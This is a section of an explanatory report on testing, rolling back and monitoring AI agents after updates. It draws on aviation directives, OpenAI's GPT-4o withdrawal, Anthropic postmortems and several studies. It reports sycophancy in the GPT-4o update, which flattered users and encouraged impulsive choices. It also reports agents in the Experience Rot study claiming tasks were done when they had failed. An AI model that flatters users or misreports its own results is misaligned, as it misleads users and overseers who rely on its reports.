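Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) reports that one model of a computer that moves control surfaces on the wings and tail was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the aircraft could have pitched hard enough to exceed its structural limits. Earlier software did not have this weakness, so Airbus told airlines to return to version L103+, which it estimated would take three hours of labour per aircraft.

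EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), issued on 28 November and effective from 23:59 UTC the next day, made it compulsory for airlines to restore the older version before an affected aircraft's next flight. It allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The FAA (2026) records that it issued a matching US order, also dated 28 November. Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the work, according to Airbus (2025).

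Technicians uploaded the older software where the equipment allowed it. Some computers could not take an upload, and some aircraft had no means of loading one. In either case, the airline had to replace both computers with units that already held a suitable version. The trade publication ch-aviation reported that the older A320s needed this hardware change.

EASA acted after one incident and a preliminary assessment that called the computer a "possible contributing factor". Waiting for proof would have been hard to justify when the possible harm was the loss of an aircraft and the remedy usually took a few hours. A trial on a few aircraft would probably not have revealed the fault, because it depended on a rare solar event. The airlines could respond quickly because the older version was still available and Airbus knew that the fault did not affect it.

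Reverting also required changes outside the computer. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, required airlines to amend flight manuals to suit each aircraft's configuration. It also accepted unaffected computers other than those with L103+. The retailer may similarly have to restore the help pages and staff guides that described the older agent.

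### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

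The update generally did well in automatic tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

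The small trial failed because it measured whether users liked the model, and people often like agreement. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI then used similar ratings to help judge the result. A retailer that judges its AI agent by customer satisfaction could make the same mistake, because customers rarely complain about refunds they didn't deserve.

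OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. At that scale, changing the instructions was a sensible first step, although it put another new version into service with little time for testing.

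OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when it cannot measure them precisely and user trials look good. The retailer could likewise block a release when an experienced reviewer objects in writing, until someone has investigated the objection. OpenAI also suspects that the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A retailer that changes its agent's instructions and its refund tool in the same week should therefore test the two changes together.

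### What the older agent returns to

An older version of an agent will not behave as it did before if its memory, tools and tasks have since changed. Many agents keep notes between conversations. If the faulty version noted that a customer "never needs to return items", the restored version may read the note and repeat the mistake. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes an agent whose lasting knowledge is stored in numbered versions, which staff test before use and can later restore. *ChronoMem* (2026) presents a system that returns an agent's whole memory to an earlier state, and contrasts it with a commercial product that restores single entries.

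A memory restored from a snapshot lacks anything added after the snapshot was taken, such as a complaint the customer made yesterday. Restoring single entries avoids this, but staff have to find the bad entries first. The retailer can make this easier by recording which version of the agent wrote each entry.

Unfinished tasks are harder to reverse. If customers start 200 returns a week and each takes two weeks, about 400 are in progress at any time, so withdrawing a version that serves 5% of customers would leave about 20 half done. The older version may be unable to follow the newer one's plan, or may repeat a refund that has already been issued. People can finish 20 cases themselves, but if the withdrawn version served every customer, the retailer would need the older agent to take over all 400 and check the order and payment records before continuing. Nubank reduces the risk of duplicate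 actions by building its tools so that repeating a request has no further effect.

The update may also have changed the agent's tools. Suppose it replaced the refund tool with one that expects cents instead of dollars. The older agent would ask for a refund of 60, meaning $60, and the customer would receive 60 cents. The retailer should restore the old tool along with the old instructions, and remove any permissions it granted for the update. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes software that compares versions' tools, permissions, memory access and approval rules. Staff who ran this comparison before the release would see what they may later have to restore.

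Sometimes the retailer cannot return to the old version because the supplier has retired the model it used. The retailer can run its old instructions on a newer model, but that is a new version. When Nubank moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customers' details before replying unless explicitly instructed to. Adding one instruction fixed this, and the agent then did better than before on most measures. Gupta and colleagues run their full set of tests before any change of model. The retailer should do the same before its old model is retired, since it will have little time for testing in an emergency.

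Reverting also brings back the faults that the update fixed. Suppose an update cut the agent's harmful errors from 40 a week to 20, but the new version also sends one customer's data to a stranger every week. Reverting would bring back 20 errors a week, which would cost $600 at $30 each. That is probably worth paying to stop the leaks. But if the update had closed a security hole that attackers now know about, reverting could be more dangerous. The retailer could then keep the agent off and have people take over, or block only the tool that leaks the data. Nubank can also replace a single part, because it numbers its instructions, routines and tool descriptions separately. However, a combination that nobody has used before needs its own tests.

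### Confirming recovery

After reverting, staff should check which version is running on every server. The retailer's log records the version with each action, so the number of new actions by the withdrawn version should fall to zero and stay there. Staff can then rerun the conversations that exposed the fault on the restored version, using a copy of the records so that a mistake harms nobody.

They also need to watch the agent with real customers, where a large improvement is much easier to confirm than a full recovery. If the faulty version made errors in 2% of its actions, finding no errors in 150 randomly chosen actions is enough to conclude that the rate is now lower, provided reviewers miss nothing. Showing that the rate is back below 0.2% takes 1,500 clean reviews, or more than four weeks' work. The retailer can resume normal service before then, but it should keep the extra limits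 on refunds until the longer check is complete.

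## What an update does to the evidence gathered before it

Many agents change before reviewers can complete 1,500 clean reviews, which takes about a month. Suppose the retailer updates its agent every two weeks. At 340 random reviews a week, each version gets 680. If reviewers find no errors, the rule of three puts that version's error rate below 3/680, or 0.44%. The count starts again with each update, so the retailer could go on for years without showing that the version in service has an error rate below 0.2%.

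It could reach 0.2% only by counting part of the old version's record as evidence about the new version. That is reasonable if the two versions fail in similar ways, but often they don't.

### Fewer errors, but different ones

An update can lower the average error rate and still do more harm. Under the guesses used earlier, the agent makes about seven errors a week in lookups, 20 in changes to orders and addresses, and 12 in refunds. Suppose a new version cuts order and address errors to five but raises refund errors to 20. The total falls from 39 errors a week to 32. But if a lookup error costs £5, an order or address error £20, and a refund error £60, the weekly cost rises from £1,155 to £1,335.

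The retailer would also be checking for the old version's mistakes rather than the new one's. Its reviewers have learned to check addresses, its planted errors copy the old mistakes, and its sampling rates follow the old error rates. If it lets refunds through whenever the agent reports high confidence, that threshold may fail too, because the new version may report high confidence in different cases.

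In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured how often an improved model gets worse at something. They compared an older and a newer version of a model in five pairs, all small open-weight models and each pair from the same family. Average accuracy rose by four to 20 percentage points. Yet on a set of programming problems, each newer model failed at least 8% of the problems its predecessor had solved (10 to 17 problems). Random sampling was turned off, so these failures were not just unlucky runs.

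Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that would identify the newly broken answers. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence worked well only when the researchers already knew which questions the old model had got right. They then tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three trials they describe in detail, because the old model also gave wrong answers where the new one had been right. These results come from small models on exam-style tests, so the rates are a poor guide to how a retailer's agent would perform. But they show that an update can raise average accuracy and still break answers the old version got right.

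A change to a tool can make an agent's past experience misleading. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents completed a task in a simple calendar, task list or mail service. The researchers then changed one detail without telling the agents, such as whether priority 1 means the highest or the lowest. (Real interfaces to the task manager Todoist differ on this.) The service still accepted requests in the old form and gave no error.

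| Agent's earlier experience | Success when the documentation left out what the numbers mean |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| With the current tool | 100% |
| With the tool before the change | 23% |

Experienced agents copied their earlier request instead of checking. Even when the tool's definition listed the new field name, they succeeded only 49% of the time. With complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with the agent reporting that the task was done. Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Having them read back the stored result after each change worked but more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

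### Changes that nobody announced

The retailer can start a new count for a new version only if it knows there is one, and some changes come without notice. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues also described how hard it is to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and to check each new feature before it goes into use.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why Claude's answers got worse for some users that August and September. On 5 August, a fault began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer documents. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers. Two days later, at the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of the model's requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some customers met the fault repeatedly.

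A repair exposed another of the three faults. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024 for an error in how the system chose its next word. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault.

Anthropic ran tests and released changes to small groups first, but the tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, and the company opened its investigation late that month. It had not noticed the effects of the changes before then, so it could hardly have warned customers about them.

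Three deliberate changes to Claude Code had unintended effects that led to complaints in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company first lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster, and told users so in the product. It then released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, so the agent carried on working without the reasoning behind its earlier steps. Finally, Anthropic added an instruction to keep the text between tool uses to 25 words. Several weeks of testing had found no harm from this instruction, but a wider set of tests later found a 3% drop, and the company removed it four days after its release.

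Each change reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. A retailer that bought the service would have seen the same vague decline in its own results.

Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model and give notice before retiring it. The retailer should ask for both, though a fixed version would not have prevented the routing fault. The retailer can also run the same 100 practice conversations every night and compare the results. If each conversation went to a single server, the routing fault would have affected fewer than one of the 100 on average when it affected 0.8% of requests, and about 16 at the worst hour. A nightly test of this size can detect a large change within a day but will usually miss a small one.

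### How much the old record is worth

Let *w* be the share of its weight that old evidence keeps at each update. If *w* is 0.5, 680 clean reviews of the previous version count as 340, and those of the version before it as 170. Over many versions the total approaches

680 + 680*w* + 680*w*² + … = 680 ÷ (1 − *w*)

| *w* | Reviews in effect | Upper limit on the error rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
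| 0 | 680 | 0.44% |
| 0.12 | 773 | 0.39% |
| 0.25 | 907 | 0.33% |
| 0.55 | 1,511 | 0.20% |
| 0.8 | 3,400 | 0.09% |

To reach 1,500, the retailer needs a *w* of about 0.55, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Earlier versions contribute 820 of the 1,500, so on the morning of an update, before anyone has reviewed any of the new version's actions, the formula already puts the new version's error rate below 3/820, or 0.37%. That limit is lower than two weeks of the new version's own reviews could support.

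The value of *w* also implies a typical size for the change in error rate after an update. For a rate of 0.2%, the standard error is about 0.12 percentage points after 1,500 reviews and 0.16 after 820. Shrinking the record from 1,500 reviews to 820 is therefore about right if a typical update moves the rate by √(0.16² − 0.12²), or about 0.1 percentage points, for example from 0.2% to 0.3%. The retailer would struggle to confirm this from its own history, because the difference between two rates measured on 680 reviews each has a standard error of 0.24 points. A single *w* suits small movements in either direction, but it is falsely reassuring when most updates change little and an occasional one multiplies the error rate by ten.

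A clean record across versions is also hard to get. At a *w* of 0.55, the weighted total takes nine versions, or 18 weeks, to reach 1,500. An agent with an error rate of 0.2% would make about 12 errors in the 6,120 reviews done over that time. In practice, the retailer would have to discount old errors along with old reviews and estimate the error rate from the two weighted totals.

### Replacing software with a version thought to be better

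Engineers often judge that a new version is at least no worse than the old one. Regulators rely on similar judgements. Many US medical devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out what such a judgement can support, writing *c* for the probability that the new version is no worse. No simple formula converts *c*, a belief about two pieces of software, into *w*, a weight on evidence.

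Suppose the retailer knew that its old version's error rate was exactly 0.2%, and was 90% sure that the new version was no worse. In the remaining 10% of cases, nothing limits how bad the new version might be. The most pessimistic estimate of its average error rate is therefore

1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.002) = 10.2%

If 680 reviews then find no errors, the cautious estimate of the error rate falls to about 0.21%, because a very bad version would almost certainly have produced an error in them. More clean reviews cannot bring the estimate below 0.2%, since a version that is no worse than the old one may be exactly as bad. The old record therefore helps, but it cannot support an estimate below the old version's error rate. It also helps only if the retailer knows that rate, and two weeks of reviews per version are not enough to establish it.

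Even if developers are certain that the new version is no worse, they cannot count the old version's whole record as evidence for it. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the old system fails about once in 1,000 uses on average, and the new one passes 10,000 tests. Treating the old record as the new system's own would give an expected failure rate of one in 12,100, while the cautious calculation gives one in 7,200. The cautious figure is higher because an improvement may replace a failure rate that tests would quickly expose with a lower one that could go undetected through thousands of tests, which makes passing them weaker evidence.

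*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how many test miles without a death two versions of a self-driving car need to support the same strong safety claim. Version A needs 69 million and version B needs 170 million, even though A has already driven its 69 million and the assessor is 80% confident that B is safer. The assessor has direct grounds to believe that the engineers met their safety goal for A, but only the weaker belief that B is probably better than A.

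*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) comes closest to putting a number on *w*. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions, which the assessor is 90% sure are no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter cases then replace about 120 summer ones, which corresponds to a *w* of 0.12, well below 0.55. The figure falls as winter cases accumulate, because each further batch adds less than the one before. It also doesn't transfer directly to a software update, because the car's software stayed the same.

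The case for a high *w* depends on what the update changed. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that fixing a fault is more likely to help than to harm, so a *c* of 0.5 would be cautious. Adding a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system justifies much more confidence, with a small doubt about whether the check causes new problems. If the retailer only adds a block on refunds larger than the order, it can keep nearly all of its old record, but if it switches to a new model, it has little reason to keep any of that record until it has compared the two models.

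The retailer could also update less often. A version that stayed in service for five weeks would get 1,700 reviews, enough for a limit of 0.18% without counting reviews of earlier versions. Fewer updates would also mean fewer chances to introduce a fault. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) uses a general rule that the risk of at least one violation over several rounds of changes is at most the sum of the risks in each round. If every update had a 2% chance of introducing a severe fault, 26 updates a year could carry a total risk of up to 52%, and ten updates up to 20%. This advantage shrinks if the retailer puts more changes into each update. Updating less often also leaves customers with known faults for longer.

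### Replaying old cases on both versions

The retailer can learn much more from old cases by running the new version on them than by discounting them. A replay could go like this:

1. Save each reviewed case with the conversation up to the agent's action, the records as they stood, and the reviewer's verdict. Keep every known error as well.
2. Set up a copy of the retailer's systems from which nothing can reach a customer or a bank.
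3. Run both versions on each case several times, because even an unchanged agent varies from run to run.
4. Let software compare the actions. Where the new version does what a reviewer has already approved, nobody needs to look again.
5. Ask a reviewer to judge the remaining actions without knowing which version took them.
6. Count the newly broken cases and the newly repaired ones separately.

Suppose the retailer replays 1,500 correct old actions and the new version does something different in 5% of them. Staff then have 75 actions to judge, which takes a little over a day. If all 75 are harmless, the new version's error rate on cases like these is probably below 0.2%. Ordinary reviews would take more than four weeks to establish this.

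A replay covers only what customers asked in the past. If the new version words a question differently, the customer's recorded answer may no longer fit, so the comparison is most reliable up to the first point where the two versions' outputs differ. The replay will also repeat any approval a reviewer gave to an incorrect refund.

*AgentEval* (2026) tests each step of an agent's work separately. In a pilot, it flagged 23 apparent declines, of which eight were genuine, 12 borderline and three false. In one case, someone had replaced a structured instruction for a customer-service agent with a looser one. The agent became worse at filling in the details for an account lookup, which spoiled the later steps, and the team reverted the change within hours. Someone still has to judge the borderline cases, but 23 flags are few enough to review.

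Replays can also show which old precautions have become unnecessary. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) recorded 118 failures by AI agents that maintained his personal files. He replayed five of them with and without the rule or check he had added in response. In the replays, Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the five tasks. In three of those, the failure did not recur even without the fix. In the fourth, it recurred whenever the check was missing.

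However, he ran each condition only three times. With so little evidence, the retailer could drop a rule about the tone of emails, but not a limit on payments.

### Reviewing more after a change, and keeping results apart

A replay cannot reveal errors on requests that nobody made before, so staff also need to review more of the new version's first real actions. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 1% and reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see. They will find the first error after about 143 reviews on average, which takes 2.1 working days at the usual 68 reviews a day. If colleagues help in the first week, staff can review 100 a day and find it in 1.4 days. Reviews then drop to 36 a day in the second week, when the colleagues get their time back. The agent would have made about 20 more harmful errors in the 0.7 days saved. Strata that the update directly affects can go back to full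 inspection until their results justify a lower inspection rate again.

The retailer's staff should record the versions of the screen and the reviewers' guidelines with each result, along with the agent's version. A diagram by Jarmak (2026) in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly ties each test verdict to the version of the work tested, the version of the checker and the environment in which the test ran. If the guidelines start to count generous refunds as errors in the same week as an agent update, the new version will look worse than the old one even if it handles refunds the same way.

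Separate records also let the retailer decide later which results to combine. If an update changed only the refund instructions and the agent behaves identically on other tasks in a replay, the retailer can keep the old results for address changes and start afresh with refunds.

### Detecting a shift with a cumulative sum

Records kept by version do not help with a change nobody knows about. A cumulative-sum chart can, because it does not need a date on which to start comparing. Page's score, which the retailer can use to restore full review, multiplies the evidence from each result. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum that is easier to keep by hand:

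*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of errors found on day *t*, and *S* starts at zero. The allowance *k* lies between the normal daily number, *λ*₀, and the number the retailer wants to detect, *λ*₁:

*k* = (*λ*₁ − *λ*₀) ÷ ln(*λ*₁/*λ*₀)

Reviewers who check the screen's flags find about 23 harmful errors a week, or 4.6 per working day. To detect a doubling to 9.2, the retailer sets *k* at 4.6 ÷ ln 2, or about 6.6, and raises the alarm when *S* reaches 10. Suppose something changes overnight after the second day:

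| Day | Errors found | Change in the sum | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | +1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 10 | +3.4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 7 | +0.4 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 12 | +5.4 | 10.6: alarm |

No single day here is extraordinary, so a manager who looked at each day alone might have explained away all four high ones. The chart adds the days together and detects a doubling after about four working days on average. If nothing has changed and the daily counts vary only by chance, false alarms are on average at least 1,024 (2¹⁰) working days apart, or about four years.

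A smaller rise takes far longer to detect. If errors go up by half, to 6.9 a day, they exceed the allowance by only 0.3 a day, and the alarm may take weeks to sound. A chart based only on the 340 random reviews would be slower still. With a similar rate of false alarms, it would need roughly 600 reviews to detect even a fivefold rise in the error rate, and by then the next update would be almost due.

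The chart cannot show errors that the screen misses, so the retailer can keep a second chart of customers' complaints, which arrive later but don't pass through the screen.

### Rechecking the screen

An AI screen's judgments can change when its underlying model is replaced. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) changed only the model behind automatic judges and kept their instructions fixed. The judges graded passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query, and the researchers compared these grades with human ones. After the switch from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with the human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions on one set of queries. Under another set of instructions, which used a list of questions as a rubric, it rose from 39.0% to 45.1%.

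The same update made one judge much worse and another somewhat better. Repeated runs of one family of models gave nearly identical totals, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Judging search results is a different task from spotting harmful refunds, but a retailer has no better reason to assume that its screen will still work with a new model.

Flags may drop after an update because the screen catches a smaller share of errors, and planted errors would reveal this. If the update cut the screen's catch rate to 60%, the screen would flag 24 harmful errors a week instead of 33. It would also miss about 24 of 60 planted errors instead of 10.

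The retailer should therefore pass its planted errors through the screen after any change to the screen or the agent, since a new version of the agent may make errors that are new to the screen. It should avoid changing both in the same week. It also has to recalibrate the threshold for sending cases to people, because a score of 0.8 from one model may mean something quite different from the same score from another.

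Automatic checks of the agent's written instructions need the same caution. Out-of-date documents were the most common kind of failure in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's record, accounting for 48 of the 118 failures. He tested an AI audit on statements he knew to be out of date, and a single run by Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught about half of them. Nearly everything it reported was correct, so a reader could easily take a short list of findings to mean that the documents contained few out-of-date statements.

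### How regulators classify changes

Regulators cannot demand a full new assessment after every change, so they try to separate the changes that matter from those that don't.

US aviation rules call a change to an aircraft design minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major, and the manufacturer must give the regulator evidence that the changed design still meets the requirements. Minor changes can go through a simpler procedure that the regulator has accepted in advance.

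For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the method and tests for each, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then release changes covered by the plan without filing a new application. This suits software that changes often, because the manufacturer must set the passing criteria before it knows the test results.

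In guidance issued in 2011, US bank supervisors asked banks to validate material changes to the models they use for decisions such as lending. The guidance also described running the original and adjusted models side by side and comparing both with actual outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, the bank was to reconsider the change before replacing the original. The guidance also covered models bought from suppliers, and the supervisors expected suppliers to monitor performance and report it to their customers.

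The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system bought from someone else takes on the provider's duties. These rules take effect on the same postponed dates as the Act's other high-risk duties.

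Aviation's test is based on the expected effect of a change. Under the FDA's plans and the EU's definition, it also matters whether someone planned for the change. For AI agents, the expected effect is an unreliable guide. A 25-word limit on text between tool uses and a routine adjustment to server traffic would both have passed as minor, but both did noticeable damage. Anthropic has since decided to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, whatever its size.

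The retailer could borrow the FDA's idea of writing the plan first, and let the replay decide how much of the old record survives:

| Change | Before release | What happens to the old record |
|---|---|---|
| New block on large refunds, nothing else | Test the block and replay a small set | Keep it |
| Reworded refund instruction | Replay all strata | Start again for refunds, and keep the rest if behaviour there is the same |
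| Changed tool | Replay every action that uses it, and remove the agent's notes on the old tool | Start again for those actions |
| New model | Full replay, a trial on a few customers and a recheck of the screen | Start again everywhere |
| Unannounced change found by a chart or nightly test | Not possible: limit refunds and replay at once | Start again from the earliest date the change could have happened |

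If a reworded instruction alters 10% of the agent's address changes in the replay, it should move down the table and count as a new model, even if the edit was one line long.
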